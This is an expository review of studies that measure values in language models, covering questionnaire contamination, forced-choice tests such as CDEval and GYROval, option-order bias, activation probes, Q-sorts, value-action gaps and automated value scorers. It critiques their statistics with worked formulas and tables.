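In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 40-item PVQ and three questionnaires about personality and morality. The table shows the average PVQ results.

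| Task | Models | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given only its number (similarity to the real text, at most 1) | 0.37 | 0.41 for a plain definition of the value |
| Fill in an item's missing key word | 57% | no baseline |
| Name the value that an item measures (F1 score, at most 1) | 0.91 | 0.10 for guessing |
| Pick the answer that earns a requested score (average error in points) | 0.35 | 2.17 for guessing |

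Han and colleagues interpret this as strong contamination. The first row does not support this, since a model that only wrote a definition of the value would have done slightly better than average. The last two tasks require no memory of the questionnaire, because anyone who reads about a woman who tries never to annoy people can pick conformity from a list of ten values and see that "very much like me" earns the top score.

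The evidence is stronger for individual models. Across the four questionnaires, GPT-5 supplied the missing word 79 percent of the time, twice the average rate. Its versions of the items were also closer to the originals (0.56) than definitions were (0.32).

Han and colleagues did not test whether this knowledge changes a model's answers when nobody requests a particular score. A model can't have memorised new items, but if it can tell what an old item measures, it can probably do the same with a new one.

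### Why answers in situations may differ

The other reason for writing new tests is that people rarely ask a chatbot to rate itself against a portrait. They ask it for advice or give it tasks, and its questionnaire answers may be weak evidence of how it behaves in those cases.

Even for people, questionnaire answers barely predict how they rank values in a specific situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore using the 21-item PVQ. Participants also chose realistic situations that they thought revealed their culture's values, wrote how they would respond, and ranked the values behind each response. The researchers used a language model to translate those values into Schwartz's ten. The questionnaire put pairs of values in the same order as the person's ranking in the situation about 53 percent of the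 time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Translation errors could have lowered that figure, but priorities also varied with the topic. Self-direction outweighed conformity by about three to one in questions about personal life choices, and the order was reversed in questions about law and justice.

This result supports the use of scenarios, but if a woman's questionnaire answers barely predict her priorities in a given situation, her country's questionnaire scores can't serve as a norm for scenario answers. A researcher who writes new items also gives up wording that others have tested for decades and has no data on how Finns or Egyptians, for example, would answer.

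### CDEval and the pole share

*CDEval* (2023) introduced a format that later tests copied. GPT-4 wrote questions about Hofstede's six dimensions in seven domains, such as family, work and the arts, and the researchers checked them by hand. The final set has 2,953 questions, each with two reasonable options and no correct answer. For example, one question about uncertainty avoidance is how detailed a travel itinerary should be, and the options are fixed dates and places or a flexible plan.

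A model's score is its *pole share*, the proportion of its choices that fall on one named side of the contrast. GPT-4's share for the cautious side of uncertainty avoidance was 0.40, but it differed greatly by domain, at 0.27 for family and 0.59 for wellness.

The researchers sensibly used three prompt styles and presented the options in both orders, but they then gave more weight to the styles on which each model was more consistent. For GPT-4, 71 percent of the score came from a style in which it answered A or B. Baichuan-13B's score came almost entirely from a style in which it had to repeat the chosen option, so the two models were in effect given different tests.

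*CDEval* also compares models with countries by dividing Hofstede's country scores by 100. By this measure, GPT-3.5 was closer to the United States than to China or Germany. But the two numbers are not on the same scale, because a country's score depends on Hofstede's arbitrary constant, while a model's share depends on how attractive the options are. For example, one option for power distance has the respondent conform because team leaders are wiser. If a researcher changed it so that the respondent merely went along with the leader this once, more models would probably choose it, and their shares would rise even though the models had not changed. For the same reason, a share of 0.50 does not mean that a model is neutral.

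The forced choice also hides how often a model would take a side if it didn't have to. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of 60 questions without the answer options, five-sixths of its answers were balanced.

### How GYROval works

Didenko and colleagues published GYROval in September 2026 and presented it as a robust version of this kind of test. Its two axes come from Inglehart and Welzel's work. One runs from sacred to secular values and the other from obedient to emancipative values. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, and three experts screened them. The design crosses three features:

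- seven themes: arts, education, family, lifestyle, science, wellness and work
- four roles for the model: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, and judging what somebody did
- eight narrower values, four for each axis, such as scepticism (secular) and autonomy (emancipative).

This gives 7 × 4 × 8 = 224 combinations, with one scenario for each. The 225th scenario in the published file is a duplicate. Twenty models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several from Russian companies, answered in English. Two of the Russian models matched each other on every answer, leaving 19 distinct sets of answers. Eleven of the models also answered a Russian translation and took the English version again at the temperature their developers recommend.

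In an invented example, Lena's parents want her to run the family bakery, but she wants to study music. As an adviser, the model tells Lena what it would do. As an agent handling her paperwork, it has to decide which application to send. It could also make the decision for her, or say afterwards whether she was right to leave. A model might defend Lena's freedom when judging her but be more careful when acting for her.

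### Kendall's W

Didenko and colleagues wanted to know whether models keep their order when the role changes. They treated each role as a judge who ranks the models by pole share, and measured the judges' agreement with *Kendall's W*. For n models and m judges, without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here S shows how unequal the models' rank totals are. To calculate it, a researcher adds up each model's ranks, subtracts the average total, squares the differences and sums them. W is 1 if all the judges agree and 0 if every model ends up with the same total. Here are three invented models:

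| | Advising | Acting | Choosing | Judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Model C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The average total is 8, so S = 9 + 0 + 9 = 18, and W = 12 × 18 / (16 × 24) = 0.56.

W has an awkward property. Judges who rank at random get an average W of 1/m, which is 0.25 for four roles but 0.50 for two languages. Converting W to the average rank correlation between pairs of judges removes this difference, because random judges then score about 0 however many there are:

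average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

On the emancipative axis, W across the four roles was 0.740, which gives (4 × 0.740 − 1) / 3 = 0.653.

### Ranks that hold and levels that move

| What changed | Emancipative axis: W | Emancipative axis: average correlation | Secular axis: W | Secular axis: average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.740 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 0.347 |
| Theme | 0.651 | 0.593 | 0.497 | 0.413 |
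| Language | 0.951 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.791 |
| Temperature | 0.983 | 0.966 | 0.994 | 0.989 |

All of these correlations are well above chance. Those for role and theme are lower partly because each role and theme has its own scenarios, and different scenarios rank models somewhat differently even if role and theme have no effect. Didenko and colleagues shuffled scenarios between roles to estimate the correlation expected if role had no effect. The observed correlations were below this ceiling, which was 0.798 on the emancipative axis and 0.559 on the secular one, so changing the role did change the ranking. For theme on the secular axis, the ceiling was 0.436, and the observed 0.413 is consistent with theme having no effect.

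The paper does not report the reliability of a model's overall score, but Cronbach's alpha gives a rough estimate. Treating the four roles as four questions gives an alpha of about 0.88 for the emancipative axis and 0.68 for the secular axis, the latter just below the usual threshold.

The models' ranking is stable across roles mainly at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. But T-Lite, a small Russian model, ranked 19th in one role and 4th in another on the emancipative axis, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ranked 4th in one role and 18th in another on the secular axis.

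Whether this counts as stable depends partly on the standard used. Trhlik and colleagues ranked nine models on emotions and personality traits in five kinds of writing task. Their average W was 0.66, which converts to a correlation of 0.58, and they concluded that the ranking depended on the context. GYROval's W across roles, with both axes combined, was 0.69, which also converts to 0.58, but Didenko and colleagues concluded that the ranking held across roles.

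The levels varied much more between roles. Averaged over models and both axes, the share of emancipative or secular choices was 0.573 when models acted as agents, 0.619 when they chose for someone, 0.669 when they advised and 0.797 when they judged someone's behaviour. Some models hardly changed. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek V3.2's share varied by only 0.07, while the share for GigaChat 2 Max, from the Russian company Sber, varied by 0.46.

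If the effect is real, a company can't infer how a model will act on a customer's behalf from its answers about other people's choices. With 56 scenarios per role, luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the scenarios also differed between roles, and Gemini may have written more appealing emancipative options for the judging ones. Giving a model the same situation, such as Lena's, in all four roles would show whether the role itself causes the gap.

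Language had a small effect by comparison. Ten of the eleven models scored as more emancipative in Russian, but the average change, ignoring direction, was only 0.029 on that axis and 0.036 on the secular axis. When Didenko and colleagues counted each scenario once, none of the changes was significant after correction for the number of tests. In an earlier study with Hofstede's dimensions, they had found that one model's answers in different languages often differed more than different models' answers in the same language. They attribute the new result mainly to the fuller scenarios, although the framework and the models also changed.

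### How a preference for the second option could look like a value

Didenko and colleagues varied the role, theme, language and temperature, but always presented the two options in the same order. In the 141 scenarios where they could identify the emancipative or secular option from its wording, it came second 129 times (91.5 percent). The second option was also slightly longer on average and contained more hedging words, which may make models trained to be careful more likely to choose it.

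This matters because some models favour a position whatever it contains. Didenko and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 92 percent of the time. Suppose a model takes the second option without regard to content in a proportion p of cases and otherwise follows its values, which would give a share of v. If the counted option comes second in a proportion q of scenarios,

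score = (1 − p)v + pq

The table shows three invented models with identical values. Each would choose the emancipative option in 40 percent of scenarios when acting and 70 percent when judging. They differ only in how often they take the second option automatically.

| Automatic choices | Acting, q = 0.915 | Judging, q = 0.915 | Acting, q = 0.5 | Judging, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
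| 20% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

With GYROval's arrangement, the models rank in the same order in both roles, so W is 1 and they appear to have stable, different values. When the positions are balanced, the differences shrink and the order reverses between roles, so W is 0. A habit like this would also persist through translation and a change of temperature, because neither changes the order of the options.

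Option order can't explain all the results. Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose the second option only 35 percent of the time when acting, so it was clearly responding to the content. But the differences between models, which GYROval is supposed to measure, could still come partly from option order. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot with both orders found no substantial effect, but no record survives of how many scenarios or models it covered. They plan a new run with both orders on some of the models. The original study could have tested both orders without adding runs, by reversing the options in 15 of each model's 30 runs per scenario. This would have lost almost no information, because most models' 30 answers to a scenario were nearly identical.

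*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem. Didenko and colleagues had Gemini write scenarios from the ten indicators behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, then presented the two sides in random order. They also tested 65 people and reported significant results for six of the ten indicators, which leaves the test without clear support on the other four.

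GYROval has no human answers, so nobody knows whether people with secular values would choose the options counted as secular, or whether 0.797 is high. Didenko and colleagues also used a single prompt template. They cite Mizrahi and colleagues, who found that changing the template reordered models so much that W fell below 0.55 on 10 of 25 tasks. GYROval's ranking may be robust to changes in role and language but not to a reworded instruction.

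### What the activations can show

Didenko and colleagues also examined the internal workings of four small open models. As a model processes a scenario, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict the model's answer from these numbers.

The probes were right 68 to 97 percent of the time, and each did better than always guessing the model's most common answer. But each probe had only 60 scenarios for both training and testing. For Google's Gemma 2 on the emancipative axis, the probe got 58 right, while always guessing "emancipative" would have got 54. The researchers also reported accuracy for whichever layer worked best, which inflates the result.

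The researchers then calculated the average difference between the activations behind the two answers and inserted it into the model as it answered. At the best layer, this changed 50 to 100 percent of the choices. When they transferred the difference from one model to another, the effect depended on the direction. On the secular axis, the difference from T-Lite changed Qwen3's choice in all nine scenarios where the two models disagreed. The reverse transfer changed T-Lite's choice in one of the nine. With so few scenarios, the true rate could be anywhere from 70 to 100 percent for the first transfer and from 2 to 44 percent for the second.

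Didenko and colleagues regard these results as strong support for the test's validity. But the counted side was nearly always the second option, so a pattern that meant only "choose the second option" could have produced all of them. In three of the four models, the intervention worked as well at the first layer as at any other, before the model had done much with the text. This resembles altering the input more than changing a value. The researchers had set aside 40 control scenarios, on which the models agreed, but did not analyse the activations for them.

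### Making people and models rank the same statements

The Q-sort in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (June 2026) keeps habits such as agreeing with everything out of the scores. People and 12 models ranked its 140 moral statements, such as that everyone should reject discrimination. Participants had to fill nine columns, each with a fixed number of places:

| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
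|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The models listed all 140 statements from highest to lowest priority, and the researchers cut the list into the same columns.

Participants had to reject statements they believed. Each had to put 20 statements in columns −3 and −4, which were labelled "clearly wrong" and "extremely unacceptable", although most people would accept nearly all 140 statements. In the typical ranking for the largest group of participants, "Protecting civil liberties is a core moral task of any just society" is in column −4. These people probably meant that it mattered less to them than the other statements, but a reader who trusted the label would conclude that they found it extremely unacceptable.

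The choice of statements affects the ranking too. Forty-two of the 140 statements concern the welfare of all people, while three of Schwartz's 19 narrower values have none. The top three columns hold only 36 statements, so someone who cared about everyone's welfare above all else could not fit all 42 there.

For the human sample, the researchers recruited 35 people living in 22 countries through personal networks. All but four were under 35. A sample like this can reveal different ways of ranking the statements, which is the usual aim of a Q-sort, but it can't represent any country's culture.

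To find these viewpoints, the researchers correlated people rather than statements. People with similar rankings form a *factor*, and each factor has a typical ranking. The researchers found three factors, based on 22, 8 and 5 people. Leaving out any one person hardly changed the factors, though the smallest was the least stable.

The names of the second and third factors seem to be attached to the wrong factors. The third is called "Liberty & Accountability", but its bottom column includes the statement that governments should not tightly control information, and its top column is mostly about helping people who suffer. The second, "Civic Decency", has the freedom to choose one's partner, career and way of life at the top. The comparison with models doesn't depend on the names, but any description of what the human groups valued does.

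### When consistent rankings can't be scored

Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two temperatures. Some models, such as Qwen3-32B, gave the same ranking all ten times, but the correlation between GPT-5.1's rankings was only 0.47 at temperature 0.

The main measure of similarity to people is flawed because it depends more on how a model's rankings differ from one another than on its priorities. The researchers mapped the 140 statements in three dimensions for people, using the three typical rankings as coordinates, and compared this map with one for each model. They built each model's map with principal components analysis of its ten rankings, which picks up the differences between them. If a model has firm priorities, its rankings barely differ and there is almost nothing to analyse. Qwen3-32B has no score for this reason. At temperature 0, the very consistent Gemini 2.5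 Pro scored 0.07, while the erratic GPT-5.1 had the highest score, 0.37. GPT-5.1's map mainly shows which statements moved together from run to run, rather than which ones it ranked highest.

The same study also includes a simpler measure, the correlation between each model's average ranking and the human factor it matched best. The typical correlation was 0.14 and the highest 0.33, so none of the models ranked the statements much like any of the three groups.

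Even that result may depend on the prompt. When the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1 but kept every statement and column the same, its new average ranking correlated with the old one at 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Each average came from three runs. Given how much GPT-5.1 varies between runs, two such averages should correlate at about 0.73 if the wording made no difference, so the new instructions changed most of the ranking.

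## Comparing stated values with choices, free text and real use

If a questionnaire, a forced choice and a freely written answer all measure the same values, they should rank a model's priorities in roughly the same order. Psychologists call this agreement *convergent validity*. It would be stronger evidence that the tests measure values than stable results on one test would be. A habit of picking high numbers or the second option affects only some formats, so it is unlikely to produce the same ranking in all of them.

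### Stated values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested whether seven models choose actions that match their stated values. They combined 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 of Schwartz's more specific values into 7,392 cases. In each case, a model rated its agreement with a value, such as social power, and then chose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one opposing it.

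They measured the match with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match, and treated "disagree" as the answer to detect. The average ran from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. Yet statements and actions differed in only 14 to 19 percent of cases. The two figures give opposite impressions because the models agreed with most values. The published results imply roughly these counts for GPT-4o mini:

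| | Chose the action for the value | Chose the action against it |
|---|---|---|
| Said it agreed with the value | 5,508 | 415 |
| Said it disagreed | 729 | 740 |

F1 = (2 × 740) / (2 × 740 + 415 + 729) = 0.56

The mismatch rate of 15 percent is not much lower than the 20 percent that a model would have had if it made the same statements but always chose the action supporting the value. Although the F1 score does not show it, GPT-4o mini's statements do help predict its choices. It chose the opposing action in 50 percent of cases after rejecting a value and in 7 percent after endorsing it. Its statements are still a poor guide to its choices when it rejects a value.

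Some mismatches may come from the written actions. On the topic of work in India, one model rejected social power but chose to delegate tasks and hold a team to deadlines. Many people who dislike dominating others would do the same as managers. The model also only picked a sentence describing an action and, as in GYROval's acting role, did not carry anything out.

Stated values can also change during a conversation. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave models the PVQ after simulated conversations on different topics, and added tasks meant to show behaviour. They measured *rank-order stability*, which is whether respondents keep their ranking relative to one another on a value, and *ipsative stability*, which is whether a respondent keeps the same order of values. Mistral, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and Qwen models were more stable than Llama 2 and Phi. When the models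 played personas, rank-order stability was low, and it fell further as conversations grew longer. All these models are old, but the result suggests checking whether a new model's persona keeps its questionnaire score through a conversation before using that score to predict what the model does later in it.

### How responses get their value labels

A more realistic measure of behaviour is what a model would write to a user. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, a paper they have since revised, compared this with questionnaire answers in eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss families. They used a collection of responses from Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, who had built it in four steps:

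1. They selected 104 real queries that people had sent to chatbots, to a Reddit forum or to the advice column Dear Abby.
2. GPT-4o wrote five different responses to each query, which gave 520 query–response pairs.
3. A total of 681 people took part, about 46 for each pair. They rated how similar the response was to their own thoughts and filled in the 21-item PVQ.
4. The researchers tagged a response with a value if people's ratings of it correlated at 0.3 or more with their scores on that value.

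Under this method, a response counts as benevolent if benevolent people identify with it, whether or not it sounds benevolent. Han and colleagues chose it because, by the same standard, only 5 and 10 percent of texts sampled from two earlier collections matched their labelled values. But the standard can exclude texts that plainly express a value. Nearly everyone would agree with advice to comfort a grieving friend, for example, so ratings of that advice could not separate benevolent people from others.

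Chance also explains some of the correlations. With 46 raters, about 4 percent of correlations would be above 0.3 or below -0.3 even if responses and values were unrelated. Across the 5,200 combinations of response and value, that is about 220 correlations. The researchers found 549, so as many as two-fifths of them could be due to chance.

### From response probabilities to a profile

Song and colleagues did not ask the models to rate these responses. They calculated how probable it was that a model would write each one, word for word, in reply to the query. The score for a value c is

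score(c) = average over queries of [average log P(response | query) for the responses tagged with c]

The average covers only queries that have at least one response tagged with c. Ranking the ten scores gives the model's value profile.

The formula does not compare a response with the other four responses to the same query, which can distort the ranking. Here is an invented example:

| | Log probability of the tagged response | Average for all five responses | Difference |
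|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1, self-direction | −68 | −65 | −3 |
| Query 2, benevolence | −122 | −130 | +8 |

Self-direction scores higher (−68 versus −122). But the model was slightly less likely to write the self-directed response than the typical alternative, and much more likely to write the benevolent one. The responses to query 2 may have low probabilities simply because they are longer.

Song and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated their main comparison using the average log probability per *token* (a word or part of a word), which largely removes the effect of length. Averaging per token doesn't correct for queries whose answers are all hard to predict, but subtracting each query's average, as in the last column, would.

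### Two questionnaires agree, but the profile does not

The table shows the average rank correlations over the eight models. The personality questionnaires measure five broad traits, such as agreeableness.

| | Values | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire with short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Response probabilities with long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Response probabilities with short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

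For values, the correlation between response probabilities and the long questionnaire ranged from −0.08 for the smaller Qwen 3 model to 0.72 for the larger Qwen 2.5 model. With only ten values to rank, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and every model except the larger Qwen 2.5 was well below that.

The figure of 0.74 is a generous benchmark, because the short PVQ is an abridged version of the long one and many of the portraits are nearly the same. It would be more informative to know how well the response probabilities agree with themselves, for example when half of the queries produce one profile and the other half a second. Two noisy measures can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing:

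highest expected correlation = √(reliability of first × reliability of second)

If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.74 and the probability profile has a reliability of 0.30, the limit is about 0.47. The observed 0.31 would then be about two-thirds of that limit, and the disagreement would look much smaller.

The reliability appears to be low. In the long PVQ, the value that an item measures explained 53 percent of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23 percent for random groupings of items. For the response probabilities, it explained about 4 percent, which is no better than chance. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that consistent questionnaire answers do not reflect a stable disposition. But the responses are weak measures even for people. When the researchers used some raters to set the tags and others to test them, the value explained 8.4 percent of the variation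 in the average ratings, compared with 2.3 percent by chance.

That human check does show that the tags contain some information. People's questionnaire scores also predicted which responses they identified with, even among raters whose data was not used to set the tags. Song and colleagues argue that we should therefore expect some agreement in models too.

The comparison isn't quite equal, because the people rated the responses, whereas the human counterpart to a response probability would be what they would have written to a stranger who asked for advice. In the survey of four Asian countries in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, people's questionnaire answers barely predicted which values they put first in a specific situation. Poor agreement between the two is therefore not unique to language models.

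### Questions that reveal what they measure

Song and colleagues argue that models answer questionnaires so consistently because it is obvious what each item is about. A model that reads about someone with "a forgiving nature" can tell that the item is about agreeableness, and can then answer every such item in the same agreeable way.

To test this, they asked seven of the models whether each item measured each value or trait. The average F1 score was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for the *Value Portrait* pairs. Next they rewrote 84 questionnaire items to make the subject less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

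| Share of variation explained by what the item measures | Original items | Rewritten items | Random groupings, original items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values (PVQ-40) | 53% | 43% | 23% |
| Personality | 49% | 24% | 9% |

Consistency dropped in all eight models for personality, but in only five for values, where the drop was not statistically significant. These cues therefore leave most of the consistency in the value questionnaire unexplained. Rewriting can also make an item worse by making it ambiguous. For example, someone who keeps talking after everyone else has finished may be talkative, lonely or rude. Giving the rewritten items to people would show whether their answers also become less consistent.

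A comparison of four models before and after *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests, also supports this. Tuning raised the share explained for the original value items from 42 to 61 percent on average but left it at about 45 percent for the rewritten ones. This suggests that tuned models respond more strongly to a value when it is easy to recognise. The pattern was the same in all four pairs, but four pairs is a small sample.

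### Personas that change only the questionnaire

Song and colleagues also told seven models to play people of a certain sex, age, education or political outlook. They compared how each role changed a model's value profile with how that group differs in the European Social Survey. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when opposite.

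| Persona | PVQ-40 | Response probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Below university | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University or more | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.03 |

They conclude that questionnaires overstate how well models can play such people. The average supports this, but it hides a pattern in the last column. Men and women differ from the average person in opposite directions, so a model whose profile changed in the same way whichever persona it received would get a positive similarity for one sex and an equally negative one for the other. The first three pairs of figures look very much like this.

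Song and colleagues compared each persona with no persona. Adding any persona may shift the probabilities in the same direction and hide the difference between personas. Comparing the male persona directly with the female one would cancel this common shift.

The responses may also be part of the problem, since personas can fail on them even when the model answers on a rating scale. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same collection of responses while playing different people, and the results again matched real groups poorly. The male persona scored 0.51 points higher on conformity than the female one, while the gap between European men and women is 0.02.

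### Three kinds of answer to the same situation

The largest comparison of methods is from August 2026. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, took 5,144 situations from four collections, one of them *Value Portrait*, and gave them to 35 configurations of open models. A configuration is a model with fixed settings, and 15 of the 35 were base models without instruction tuning. For each situation, the model did three things:

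- It rated each prewritten response on its own.
- It chose between the responses in pairs, and saw every pair in both orders.
- It wrote a free answer without seeing the prewritten ones.

To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers scored each choice 1 if the model had rated that response higher, 0 if lower and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. They averaged the scores and subtracted 0.5, the average expected by chance. The median result was 0.228, which means a typical configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time, counting ties as half. On the *Value Portrait* situations, the figure was only 62 percent.

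Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers for this test. All 17 were above chance in every collection, and ten also met the strict requirements the researchers had set in advance. Most of the remaining 18 were base models, and because they did not answer in the required format, we cannot tell whether their ratings and choices would agree.

The researchers then used an automatic scorer to label the texts with Schwartz's values and ranked the ten values for each kind of answer. These are the median rank correlations for the 17 configurations:

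| Compared profiles | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |

The profile from the 40-item PVQ was almost unrelated to the one from free answers, with a correlation of 0.037 over 14 configurations.

Part of the 0.73 comes from the design, because the ratings and choices use the same prewritten responses and labels. If most of those responses promote kindness and few promote power, benevolence will rank above power in both profiles almost regardless of what the model prefers. Situations affect free answers similarly, since a question about a sick friend tends to get a kind reply from anyone.

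Chetvergov and colleagues corrected for this by checking whether profiles from the same situation were more alike than profiles from randomly paired situations. For ratings and free answers, the median gain in cosine similarity was only 0.07. They treat this result as provisional because the scorer found values in too few of the answers.

GLM-4.7's answers to one situation from *Value Portrait* varied with the method. When it rated the responses, it gave its highest rating to one about support and financial advice. In the paired choices, it chose a different response in all eight comparisons that included it. When it wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. Each answer is sensible, but averaging the three would produce a profile that describes none of them.

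The models were far more consistent when choosing between their own earlier answer and a prewritten one. They nearly always preferred their own, with a median of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. This preference may not reflect values, because a model's own answer fits the situation and has the model's style and level of detail, while many of the alternatives are short descriptions of an action. Option order also affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it, by up to 16 percentage points.

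### How programs find values in free text

Before researchers can compare free answers with anything else, someone has to decide which values they express. With thousands of answers, that is usually another language model. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, do it in stages:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo breaks the text into short statements that could reveal a value. From a diary entry about finding money, it extracts that the writer generously gave the money to a police officer.
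2. ValueLlama, a small Llama model that they trained for the purpose, judges whether the statement is relevant to a given value, such as benevolence.
3. If it is, the score is the probability that the statement supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the score would be 0.85.
4. The researcher averages the scores for each value over all the statements.

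ValueLlama correctly classified relevance for 90 percent of 200 test items and support or opposition for 91.5 percent. But the items came from psychological questionnaires, whose statements are much more direct than most chatbot answers.

Ye and colleagues argue that their method is more valid than questionnaires because its scores for related values correlate as theory predicts. Across 17 models, pairs such as individualism and self-direction correlated at 0.57 on average, compared with 0.21 for questionnaires. They suggest this is because ValueLlama, the scoring model, has learned which values are related and applies those relationships when scoring. If so, part of the 0.57 correlation comes from the scorer and would appear whatever the 17 models had written.

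They also tested whether the scores predict behaviour. A simple classifier used them to predict which models were safer according to a safety benchmark. It was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent when it used questionnaire scores. However, the free answers were replies to prompts from the same benchmark's data. When a model refuses to help with a crime, it gets a good safety score, and its refusal also gives the scorer a text about protecting people. The questionnaire scores were not based on such text, so predicting safety was much easier with the new method.

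Different scoring methods also give different results for the same answers. Chetvergov and colleagues compared five methods. The one based on ValueLlama found a value in 53 percent of answers, while the others found one in 96 or 97 percent. Another scorer, FULCRA, found several values in nearly every answer. ValueLlama and FULCRA each gave the same top value as another program, DeBERTa, only about a third of the time.

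Some of this is a matter of definition. "You don't have to obey your parents" mentions conformity but opposes it, and DeBERTa detects the mention but not the opposition. People find the task hard too. Three annotators labelled 200 answers, and their agreement was 0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. FULCRA's labels were closest to the annotators' majority labels, but that comparison covered only 91 of the answers.

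None of the five methods agreed with *Value Portrait*'s own tags, and the typical correlation was near zero. The tags are based on which people identify with a response, whereas the scorers judge what the response expresses. This difference probably also explains part of Song and colleagues' finding that models could not recognise what the *Value Portrait* items measure, since the text may not contain that information.

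### Judge models and the claim that models reflect their country

An alternative to extracting statements is to have several models grade each answer. Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-GLOBE*, used such a panel to compare four American and four Chinese models of the time, including GPT-4 and Ernie 4.0, on the nine GLOBE dimensions. The models answered 900 open questions, such as whether bonuses should depend on merit. Four judge models then graded each answer from 1 to 7. The researchers graded 216 answers by hand and used 144 of them to find the weights that best reproduced the human grades:

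final grade = 0.619 × GPT-4 + 0.433 × Claude 3 Opus − 0.016 × Ernie 4.0 + 0.014 × Qwen − 0.372 if the answer is in Chinese + a constant

The formula predicted the remaining human grades well, with an average error of 0.64 points. But it gives almost no weight to the two Chinese judges, so the grades come almost entirely from two American models. It also lowers the grade of every Chinese answer by 0.372 points on every dimension, which is more than the gap between the two groups of models on five of the nine dimensions. On performance orientation, for example, the American models averaged 4.53 and the Chinese ones 4.37. Without the deduction, the Chinese models would have scored 4.74, ahead of the American ones. The deduction may well correct a real bias in how the judges grade Chinese text, but the comparison depends heavily on its size.

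Ratings on the original GLOBE questionnaire differed greatly from the open answers. On gender equality, American models averaged 3.77 on the questionnaire and 6.83 in their open answers. The two formats are not quite equivalent, because a typical questionnaire item is about whether an organisation does stress order, while the open questions are about what the model would do. GLOBE's founders had good reason to separate those two kinds of question.

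In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that models reflect the values of the country where their developers work. They took 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and had GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 agree or disagree. Each statement has a score from −2 to 2 on one or more of Hofstede's dimensions, and disagreeing reverses the sign. In their main chart, the American and Chinese models differ on all six dimensions much as Americans and Chinese people do.

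That chart exaggerates the contrast because it includes only the statements on which the two groups of models gave different answers. If the American models agree with a statement worth −1 and the Chinese ones disagree, the scores are −1 and +1. Even if the groups agreed on hundreds of other statements, the gap would not shrink, because the chart leaves those statements out. The results for all the statements look quite different, as this table shows. The American models answered in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese.

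| | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 | Chinese average minus American average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 | +0.08 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Masculinity | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 | +0.18 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 | less than 0.01 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 | +0.23 |
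| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 | −0.14 |

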